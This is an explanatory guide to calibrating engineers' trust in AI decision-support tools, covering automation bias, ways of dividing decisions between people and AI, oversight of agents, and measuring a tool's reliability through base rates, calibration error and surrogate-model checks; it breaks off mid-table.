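# Trust calibration for engineers who work with AI decision support

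## What calibrated trust means for an engineer who receives AI advice

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how well the machine does its job. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, whose researchers wrote about autopilots and chemical plants decades before language models existed. Today the machine is often a decision-support system, which offers a diagnosis, recommendation, calculation or design that a person may accept, change or reject. Here that person is an engineer, working in a design office or in a control room, where the usual term is "operator". An engineer with calibrated trust accepts sound advice and rejects unsound advice, which is difficult because the two often look the same when the engineer receives them.

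An operator in a grid control room might see a forecast that a high-voltage line will overload this afternoon. Software lists three switching actions that would each relieve the line by rerouting current through a substation. For each action, it shows the expected loading and a check that the grid would survive the loss of one more component. The operator has other alarms to deal with and perhaps ten minutes. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration assistant that works this way and leaves the final choice to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch grid company TenneT already runs a tool called GridOptions in a control room, where it offers operators several plans against congestion.

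A stress engineer at a jet-engine manufacturer has more time than the grid operator, but also far more to check. The engineer might ask an AI agent, a language model that runs software tools in a loop until it reaches a goal, to process a new set of loads. The agent returns a finished analysis with scripts, load files and a summary table. The customer sent the previous loads in newtons but the new ones in pounds-force. If the agent missed the change, every load is too small by a factor of about 4.4, yet no program has stopped with an error and the summary table looks normal. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tried an agent on a task of this kind, with a change of units in the input, at GKN Aerospace in Sweden.

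### What engineers use in 2026

The nuclear industry, which is slow to adopt new technology, is a good example of how AI is currently used. In October 2026 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length. However, most of the AI these plants have adopted is software for searching documents.

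One such product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the company developed it with three industry bodies and combined models trained on the US nuclear regulator's public papers with the industry's own operating records. NIVA launched with a "knowledge assistant" and an "operating experience assistant". According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, the pilot lasted six months, and early users include Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. A competitor, Nuclearn, has more than 65 US partners. Its software helps staff file paperwork with the government and find out how a plant solved a similar problem before.

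According to *Spectrum*, the language models in both products give their output to people and, in the passage that Slashdot quotes, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation in the short or long term, according to a Chinese summary of the same article, 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

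Software that advises on the state of the plant itself is further from routine use in nuclear power. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* reported in April 2025 that Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID monitors a plant in real time, diagnoses faults and explains them to staff, but that no commercial nuclear plant was using it yet. According to Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers have tried an Argonne system of this kind at a test facility for parts of sodium-cooled reactors, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the fault to the operators. One correct diagnosis is weak support for the engineers' conclusion that the test proved the system can be trusted in complex systems.

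The distinction matters for trust because the two kinds of tool need different checks. An engineer who doubts an answer about a regulation can read the regulation, but an operator who doubts a diagnosis has to check the instruments, one of which may be what has failed. The two kinds of tool do overlap, however. A maintenance engineer who asks a document assistant how another plant fixed a vibrating pump, and then does the same, has taken its advice on a plant action. Axios reports that NIVA's developers are also working on a troubleshooting tool, which will deal more directly with the plant.

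### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will serve their goal in an uncertain situation. This definition is close to the one in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review that calls trust an attitude instead of a belief. In its account, people form beliefs about a tool from what they see and hear of it. Those beliefs produce trust, trust produces an intention to use the tool, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow.

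Reliance, the last step in that chain, is the act of following the advice or leaving a task to the AI. Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, not the person, and means how well the AI performs the task under the current conditions. It can vary a great deal with those conditions. For example, a switching tool may be excellent on an ordinary weekday but poor when two substations are out for maintenance.

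Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of vulnerability that follows from acting. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with other things that govern behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. The objection has practical force, because trust and reliance come apart all the time:

- The grid operator remembers a bad suggestion from last month and distrusts the tool. Today there are ten minutes left and three alarms sounding, so the operator takes the top suggestion anyway. Anyone who looked only at the log would conclude that the operator trusts it.
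- A stress engineer thinks highly of the agent but does a small calculation by hand, because setting up the task would take longer than doing it. Lee and See give this as a general reason why trusted automation goes unused, along with simple lack of time to engage it.
- A company procedure requires a second calculation of every certified part. The engineer's trust in the AI may be complete, and the procedure still keeps reliance low.

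Engineers' trust in a model can also fail to match its trustworthiness. For example, a supplier might update the model overnight and make it worse at handling units, but the engineers would trust it as much in the morning as they did before.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call the overall match calibration. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a user's trust hardly changes even if a tool goes from very good to mediocre. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An engineer with high specificity might trust an agent to convert file formats but not to choose the governing load case. From here on, calibrated trust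 includes both properties, so the match has to hold case by case and not only on average.

### Four outcomes, and why more trust is the wrong goal

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the engineer accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineer accepts it** | Sound acceptance: the work goes ahead, usually faster | Over-reliance: the error enters the plant or the design |
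| **The engineer rejects it** | Under-reliance: the engineer loses the benefit and may do something worse | Sound rejection: the engineer stops the error |

An engineer who changes a recommendation has accepted part of it and rejected part, and the table applies to each part separately.

When engineers ignore a good tool, raising their general trust in it makes them accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. This reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and which effect matters more depends on the tool and the task. Lee and See describe both failures. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit, so more trust would have helped. It would not have helped on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

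Average figures hide the problem. Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations and 1,900 of them (95%) are right. Ruth accepts every one. Pieter knows that 5% are wrong, so he rejects 5% at random. Dana checks each recommendation against other evidence, catches 80 of the 100 errors, and wrongly rejects 40 good recommendations.

| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Mistaken decisions |
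|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pieter | 1,805 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 190 |
| Dana | 1,860 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Ruth correctly believes that the tool is right 95% of the time, so her trust is perfectly calibrated on average. But she treats the 100 wrong recommendations exactly as she treats the others, so her trust is not calibrated at all to individual cases. Pieter accepts 95% of the advice, which exactly matches the tool's reliability, and he does worst. Dana accepts 94% and makes less than a third as many mistakes as Pieter, a difference that their acceptance rates alone would not show.

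Ruth's policy can be reasonable. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad, accepting everything has an expected loss per recommendation of 0.05 times the loss from an accepted error. Rejecting everything has an expected loss of 0.95 times the loss from a needless rejection, assuming she has a sound way of doing the job without the tool. Accepting everything is therefore the better policy as long as the loss from an accepted error is less than 19 times the loss from a needless rejection. That is probably true for a search through old maintenance records. But for a switching action that could set off a cascade of line failures, or for a load-bearing part of a jet engine, the loss from an error may be thousands of times greater than the loss from an hour of extra work, and by the same calculation it is then better to leave the tool switched off. Dana doesn't have to accept or reject everything,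 because she knows something about the individual case.

Knowing where the tool tends to fail is most useful when its errors cluster. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 cases are familiar and the tool is right on 99% of them, while the other 200 are unusual and it is right on only 59%. The tool then makes 18 errors on the familiar cases and 82 on the unusual ones, and its overall accuracy is still 95%. If Ruth could recognise the unusual cases and checked only those, she could catch up to 82 of the 100 errors by checking a tenth of the cases.

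### Where the ideas come from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying problem in process plants. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and the skills needed to take over fade without use. Making operators keep a log does not cure the inattention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

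Bainbridge's argument about checking bears most directly on AI advice. A plant installs a computer to make decisions because it can do so faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. The grid operator with ten minutes is in nearly that position. The stress engineer is better off, because a design office can usually stop to run a separate calculation if someone allows time for it.

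Bainbridge also doubted that giving advice instead of taking control would solve the problem. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. She cites a 1980 study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. So the checking that makes Dana better than Ruth also adds to her workload, which the table above leaves out. Bainbridge also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

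In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways people go wrong with automation. As Lee and See summarise them, misuse is relying on automation when its critical assumptions do not hold, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it does have. The night shift in Bainbridge's plant may have been a case of disuse, though she does not report how good the automatic control was. Misuse and disuse correspond closely to over-reliance and under-reliance, but Parasuraman and Riley were mainly concerned with whether people use a system, while the table of outcomes concerns one piece of advice at a time.

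Lee and See then added trust to the explanation, arguing that it guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully and when procedures cannot cover every situation. Both conditions hold for a language model that writes its own analysis scripts. Later work on calibration adopted the goal named in their title, "appropriate reliance", rather than the goal of more reliance.

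### Automation bias

Over-reliance has several causes. A careful engineer can test a wrong recommendation properly and still accept it because the test was too weak to reveal the error. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output, or the lack of one, replace one's own search for evidence. This bias leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice when available evidence contradicts it. The grid operator carries out the first switching action on the list, even though it depends on a breaker listed in the shift log as out of service. The operator either does not check the log, or checks it and gives the software more weight.

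An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm. The *Royal Majesty* accident seems to be an example, judging from a short account of it. In a design office, the error is less obvious. For example, the agent's summary covers eleven load cases when the specification calls for twelve, and the engineer carefully reviews the eleven without noticing that one is missing.

Omission errors involve no explicit advice, but they fit in the table of outcomes if we treat the AI's silence as a recommendation to carry on. An engineer who carries on when something is wrong has then accepted wrong advice, which is a case of over-reliance. The remedy is different from the one for commission errors. Closer scrutiny of each recommendation can catch a commission error, but the engineer will find the missing twelfth load case only by going back to the specification and counting.

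## Dividing the work between the engineer and the AI

Before a team chooses a model or designs a screen, it has to decide which steps the AI takes and which the engineer keeps. That decision determines what the engineer will have seen and thought about when the advice arrives, and so which errors the engineer can catch. For example, an engineer who drew up a list of twelve load cases will notice when the agent returns eleven, but one who got the list from the agent probably won't notice that a case is missing.

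### Four stages, and a level for each

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the usual starting point. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, on a ten-point scale from full human control to full machine control. A plant could fully automate diagnosis and still leave the choice of action to the operator.

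Suppose a chemical plant cools a reactor vessel with water, and at 14:00 the water flow starts to fall. If nobody acts, the vessel will reach its temperature limit at 14:20 and the protection system will shut the plant down. The operator can start standby pump B, which takes four minutes to have an effect, or cut the feed to the reactor, which takes ten minutes and spoils the batch but always works. The cause is a clogged strainer upstream of both pumps, so pump B will not help.

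| Stage | Little automation | Much automation | What can go wrong with much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator pages through displays of flow, pressure and temperature | Software picks out six readings and hides the rest | It hides the suction pressure, the reading that points to the strainer |
| Analysing it | Software plots the trends and the operator works out the cause | Software shows one diagnosis: pump A is failing | The operator stops looking for other causes |
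| Deciding | The operator weighs pump B against cutting the feed | Software recommends pump B | The operator judges pump B alone and never compares it with cutting the feed |
| Acting | The operator starts the pump and watches the flow | Software starts the pump and reports that it is running | The operator reads "running" and does not see that the flow is still falling |

Errors pass from one stage to the next. If the software hides the suction pressure, the operator can reason correctly about everything on the screen and still choose pump B. An operator who makes the decision using filtered information therefore has less control than the job description suggests.

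The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a simpler scale for power plants, with five levels: manual, shared, by consent, by exception and autonomous. Under operation by consent, the automation acts when the operator tells it to. Under operation by exception, it runs mostly by itself, though operators may intervene and must approve critical decisions.

Some practitioners have found such scales of little use. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe airlines that gave their pilots rigid definitions of automation levels and later dropped the definitions. Pilots use the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in combinations that do not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The stages are more useful in practice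 than the levels, because a team can ask who does what at each stage without having to combine the answers into a single number.

### What more automation gains and loses

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant a later stage, a higher level or both. They were testing whether more automation helps people while it works but hurts them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

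For each experiment, they ranked the conditions and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. On average, more automation went with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments) but worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34, from nine). It also went with lower reported workload (−0.24) and poorer awareness of the plant's state, what it means and what will happen next, known as situation awareness (−0.29). These correlations measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how many more faults an operator would miss.

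The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team suggests that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the system, and recommends keeping them involved in the choice wherever a breakdown would be serious. At least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from four at most. In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A plausible but wrong recommendation is harder to deal with in one respect, because nothing on the screen shows that it is wrong.

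Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the correlations in those four were mostly zero. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected losses in handling failures did not appear.

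Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study should have tested a failure of the automation rather than of the plant. A valve stuck, while the software that guided the crews through the procedure kept working. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve how they manage a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the study measured awareness by asking crews which plant parameters were important, not what state those parameters were in, and that the crews did rate themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased.

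The point about the valve is a good one, so the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about what crews do when their software is wrong. But the reply doesn't provide that evidence either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work settings. A team that wants to automate the choice of action should treat the lumberjack effect as a serious possibility and test for it on its own operators by making the software fail.

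### Four ways to arrange the decision

Most decision-support systems recommend first and let the engineer respond. For example, at 14:01 the screen shows that pump A is failing and recommends pump B. The operator can check the suction pressure, which takes perhaps half a minute, or accept the recommendation immediately. Recommending first therefore makes commission errors more likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

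Having the AI recommend first suits cases where a quick test would expose a wrong answer, or where there is time to recover from one. To judge whether there is time, it helps to know the "last time to decide", which *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The last time to decide to cut the feed is 14:10. Pump B takes four minutes, so an operator who starts it by 14:06 can see that the flow has not recovered and still cut the feed in time. An operator who accepts the wrong recommendation after 14:06 will see this too late to prevent a shutdown.

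When the engineer decides first, they enter a diagnosis and an action before the software shows its own. This takes as long as an unaided decision, plus the time to settle any disagreement. The benefit is that the engineer can treat a disagreement as a sign that something needs another look. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the engineer and the software may both have relied on the same faulty sensor. Deciding first can also lead to under-reliance, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against a better one. An engineer in a hurry may also enter the first answer without much thought.

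The evidence for having the engineer work first is limited. Anchoring shows that the order affects how often people agree with the AI, but doesn't show that it affects how often they are right. Still, this order makes sense in a design office, where a stress engineer can estimate the peak stress by hand before opening the agent's report. It makes much less sense for a search through thousands of switching combinations, which no operator could do unaided in ten minutes.

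Tim Miller proposed a third arrangement in 2023, which he called "evaluative AI". The software gives evidence for and against each option, including the engineer's own, without recommending one. If the engineer proposes pump B, the software might report that pump A's motor current is unsteady, which supports the proposal. It might also report that suction pressure is low at both pumps, which counts against the proposal because a failing pump A would not explain it. It would also give evidence for and against cutting the feed. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, TenneT's GridOptions applies this idea by searching for a range of different good plans instead of a single best one. They write that this draws on operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

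That is a reasonable hope, but the operator has to read a lot. Three options with evidence for and against each make six lists, and an operator with other alarms sounding may read only the first. Evaluative AI can also fail when an option is missing, because careful evidence about two pumps will not lead the operator to the strainer if nobody thinks of it. It fits best where goals conflict, as cost and risk often do, and where the engineer has information that the software lacks.

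Under the last arrangement, the AI acts unless the operator vetoes the action. For example, the screen might show that pump B will start in 60 seconds, and the operator can cancel. This is the fastest of the four arrangements and the most prone to omission errors, because the action goes ahead even if the operator is on the phone and misses the message. It suits actions that are easy to undo, in situations where waiting would do more harm than a wrong action.

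### Approving each step or vetoing it

The NRC commissioned an experiment on this difference between consent and veto, which Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. Forty-five students who had never operated a nuclear plant trained on a simulator and then worked through an emergency procedure for a total loss of AC power. Each student was to do the 25 steps twice. In one run, the student had to approve or override the software at every step. In the other, the software went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. The students knew that the software was highly reliable but not perfect, and it was wrong on two of the 25 steps.

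With the veto, the students responded in 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 seconds when they had to approve each step. But they felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 instead of 19. They also rated their workload higher during the task, although an overall workload score taken afterwards did not differ reliably. Watkins and colleagues suggest that students had to keep track of the automation and the time left to override it, while also watching twelve gauges as a side task. Trust ratings were about the same in both runs.

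*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, the journal version of the experiment, reports that reaction time on the gauges was reliably faster under the veto, falling from 12.5 to 10.1 seconds, but the NRC report found no significant difference.

The experiment measured performance on the procedure by reaction time, so the results don't show whether the students caught the two wrong steps, or whether they caught fewer of them under the veto. This is a large gap for trust calibration, because saving a second and a half per step is no benefit if the person also approves the wrong steps faster. The experiment does show that taking a decision away from someone does not necessarily make the job feel easier.

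### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

Adding a person to check an AI can make the results worse, as it did with Pieter, who rejected advice at random. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues examines when a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as part of their evidence that human overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively.

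Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims a team might have, in increasing order of difficulty. In handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A team can achieve one aim and miss another. For example, it might take over smoothly whenever the software crashes but still accept every wrong diagnosis the software gives.

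Mica Endsley and David Kaber compared ways of dividing a control task between people and software in a laboratory experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Performance was significantly worse when people and software generated options together than when either generated them alone. Letting the software select among the options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The first result is a reason for caution when mixing an engineer's options with an AI's. The second goes against the lumberjack effect, at least for awareness, and suggests that more automation doesn't always leave people knowing less.

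### Agents that take every step

An AI agent may gather, analyse, decide and act dozens of times before an engineer sees a result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents therefore undermine the human oversight that is supposed to make them safe. No one can test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and reviewing only the finished output misses some errors, so someone has to supervise the agent while it runs. But the agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. The person instead gets repeated requests for approval and eventually stops paying close attention, which is known as "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues add that agents also revive the problem Bainbridge described, in which people's attention and skills fade.

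Their direct evidence on agents comes largely from software development. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A stress engineer who reads the agent's plan and summary table, but not its scripts, takes the same shortcut. It is less clear how far the argument applies to control rooms, where operators have formal procedures and regular simulator training that most programmers lack.

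Gaube and colleagues had published a partial answer earlier in the year. Their framework divides oversight among people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch the system's performance over weeks and redesign or retrain it, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. So a firm whose agent works too fast for anyone to follow could still compare a sample of the agent's analyses with separate calculations each month, and stop using it for the kinds of load case it handles badly. But monthly checks would not prevent the first bad switching action, which may black out a city before anyone has compiled the figures. Gaube and colleagues also accept that effective oversight is sometimes not humanly possible, and that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

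Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep oversight. They ask developers to build in pauses at strategic points and displays that help people regain context, and they ask employers to rotate supervisors and maintain their skills.

How much an agent weakens oversight seems to depend on when its work becomes hard to undo. In a design office, an agent that works on its own copy of the files can't hurt anyone until an engineer releases the part, so the firm can let it run without interruption and use the time saved for one thorough check before release. In a control room, a single action may be irreversible, so the agent has to stop before any such action and give the operator enough time to examine it. In both places, one twenty-minute review is likely to catch more errors than forty prompts that each get a few seconds.

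### Questions for choosing an arrangement

One organisation may need several arrangements. Mussi and colleagues describe railways that are exploring fully automatic rescheduling, where supervisors adjust the priorities and delay thresholds, as well as joint systems in which the dispatcher and the AI check each other's proposals. A team can go through these questions for each type of decision:

- **Is there time for a real check?** Take the last time to decide, then subtract the time the AI needs and the time a proper check takes. If nothing is left, the engineer's approval will be a formality. The choice is then between a veto, full automation and a response that engineers have worked out in advance.
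- **Can anyone undo a wrong action, and by when?** A veto is reasonable for starting a pump that the operator can stop again. It is a poor choice for opening a relief valve that may not close.
- **What does the engineer know that the AI does not?** If a field crew has just phoned to report a stuck breaker, the operator needs to compare options and not merely accept or reject one. This favours evaluative AI or letting the engineer decide first.
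- **Could the engineer do the task without the AI?** If not, asking for the engineer's answer first will produce guesses, and the team needs some other independent check.
- **Who does better alone, and on which cases?** The team needs results for the engineer alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI is better on routine cases and the engineer on unusual ones, they can split the work by case, provided that someone can tell the cases apart beforehand.
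- **What will people do if the AI stops, and what will they do if it is wrong?** Practising for a blank screen does not prepare an operator for a confident wrong diagnosis.
- **Who in the crew deals with the AI?** Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on this in the research on automation levels. If only one operator sees the evidence, a colleague's agreement adds little.
- **Where must an agent stop?** The team should name the actions that need a person's decision, and give that person the time and the information to refuse.

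## Finding out when the AI's advice is reliable

Engineers can match their trust to a tool's trustworthiness only if someone has measured it. Ruth, who accepted all 2,000 recommendations, could have caught most of the errors by checking the 200 unusual cases, but only if she had known which cases those were. The team that introduces a tool should identify such cases before engineers start using it. Otherwise the engineers will judge the tool by whatever comes up in the first few weeks, which may include no hard cases.

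### Conditions of use and test cases

The team first writes down the conditions of use, meaning the tasks, inputs and situations the tool is for. For a grid switching tool, these might include the part of the network it covers, the number of lines that may be out of service at once, the range of load and wind power, and the measurements it needs.

The list should also name what the tool does not cover. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes 15 workshops held with controllers and instructors to decide what the agents had to be able to do. Keeping aircraft safely apart is in scope. Allowing for wind is only partly in scope, because testers can switch the wind off. Resolving a conflict by negotiating with the neighbouring sector is out of scope, so even excellent test results would not show whether the agents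 can do it.

Test cases should come from the conditions in which the tool is used, but a random sample of past cases will contain too few of the hard ones. Ruth's tool was right on 59% of unusual cases, which made up a tenth of the total. A random sample of 100 cases would include about ten unusual ones, and an accuracy estimate from ten cases would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. If the team tests the tool on 200 unusual cases, the typical error falls to about 3.5 points. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that grid operators plan for adverse conditions rather than typical days, and they should test their software the same way. If the records contain no examples of a dangerous situation, the team has to simulate some.

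A perfect score on a small sample proves little. If a tool makes no errors in 60 cases of one kind, its true error rate on that kind could still be about 5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit, with 95% confidence.)

The team should then report accuracy separately for each type of case. For example, the AI might be right in 99 of 100 cases with every substation in service, and in 6 of 10 with two out. Operators can use those two figures to decide when to check its advice, which they can't do with only the overall figure of 95%.

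### Why most alarms can be false

A test set with many rare cases gives a good estimate of how reliable the AI is on each type of case, but the overall score does not predict how reliable it will be in engineers' daily work, and this is clearest with fault detectors.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 95% of the episodes that contain a fault (its sensitivity) and in 2% of the episodes that don't (its false-alarm rate). The supplier tests it on 1,000 episodes, half of them with faults, and gets 475 true alarms and 10 false ones. The supplier can truthfully advertise that 98% of the alarms were right.

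Real plants have far fewer faults. The table shows what the same detector would do over 100,000 episodes at two plants.

| | Plant with a fault in 1 of 1,000 episodes | Plant with a fault in 1 of 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a fault | 100 | 5,000 |
| True alarms | 95 | 4,750 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| **Share of alarms that are right** | **4.5%** | **71%** |
| Missed faults | 5 | 250 |
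| Chance of a fault when there is no alarm | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 370 |

The share of alarms that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate (the share of episodes with a fault), *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, even 2% of the healthy episodes outnumber the faults.

Overall accuracy is about 98% at both plants, so it doesn't show the difference. At the first plant, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

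Engineers therefore need to know how many alarms out of a hundred are real at their own plant, whatever form the display takes. Operators at the first plant who have heard only "95% sensitivity" will expect most alarms to be real, and after twenty false ones in a row they may conclude that the detector is broken. If they know that about 1 alarm in 22 is real, they can respond to an alarm by checking the instruments rather than shutting down. They also have good reason not to ignore it, because a fault is about 45 times more likely after an alarm than before it.

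The base rate of faults can change within one plant. For example, faults may be much more common in the week after maintenance, so an alarm that week deserves more trust. The team will rarely know the base rate exactly, so it should calculate the probability that an alarm is correct for both a low and a high estimate of the base rate.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. At the first plant, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 4.5% to 4.8%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. With a second detector of the same quality, about 69% of the alarms raised by both would be correct, provided that the two made errors independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, the second alarm would add almost no evidence of a fault.

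### Does 95% confidence mean 95%?

Some tools attach a probability to each answer, such as "pump A is failing, 80%". A tool has good confidence calibration if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Confidence calibration is a property of the AI, and engineers can still trust a well-calibrated tool too much or too little.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main metric. To compute it, testers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all answers. Here is an example with 200 diagnoses:

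| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 80% | 80 | 62 | 77.5% | 2.5 | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 |
| 95% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 30 | 0.1 × 30 = 3.0 |

The ECE is 1.0 + 1.0 + 3.0 = 5 percentage points, or 0.05. Despite this seemingly good score, the diagnoses with the highest confidence were wrong more than a third of the time, and an engineer is least likely to check those. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the 95% confidence were accurate, seven or more errors in 20 would happen about three times in 100,000.

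*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, for risk-averse applications, because an average can hide large errors. Here it is 30 points. Both this measure and ECE depend on how the testers choose the bins, a weakness that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out for ECE. If the testers had put the 80% and 95% answers into one bin, the largest gap would have shrunk to 8 points.

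A tool can have a low ECE without its probabilities being useful. The tool in the example was right on 137 of the 200 diagnoses. If it had stated 68.5% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the stated confidence would not have helped the engineer choose which diagnoses to check. A test should therefore also measure whether answers with higher confidence are right more often.

### Surrogate models outside their training range

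Engineers often replace a slow simulator with a surrogate model trained on the simulator's past results. In the car-safety workflow of *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026), the surrogate evaluates a design in milliseconds instead of hours, so an optimiser can try thousands of designs in one run.

A surrogate can be very accurate within the range of its training data and badly wrong outside it. Suppose an engineer trains one on simulations of a steel bracket under loads that never bend it permanently. In this data, deflection rises in proportion to load, and the surrogate may well extend that straight line to higher loads. But above a certain load, the steel yields and the bracket deflects much further. A simulator that includes yielding would predict this, but the surrogate's training data contains no examples of it.

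Surrogates don't always fail outside their training range. AI weather models face a similar problem when a heatwave exceeds anything in their training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that AI models missed far fewer record heat events than a leading physics-based system. So an input outside the training range is a reason to run the simulator, but it doesn't prove that the surrogate is wrong.

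The simplest warning is a check on the inputs. If the training data stop at an angle of attack of 12.45 degrees, ordinary software can flag 14 degrees. This works only for quantities that someone thought to list, and a new car body may differ from the training bodies in ways that no single number describes. Two other methods try to cover such cases:

- **Distance measures** compare a new input with the training data and report more uncertainty the further away it is. The network usually measures distance using features it has learned, so it can place an unfamiliar shape close to a familiar one and give no warning.
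- **Ensembles** are several models that engineers train separately on the same task. If their predictions differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. If they agree, they may still share an error, since they learned from the same data.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA tested both methods in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026). They trained surrogates of car aerodynamics only on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, then tried them on notchbacks, which are fairly similar, and on estate cars, which differ more. For each method, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar car would get a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

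| | Notchback | Estate car |
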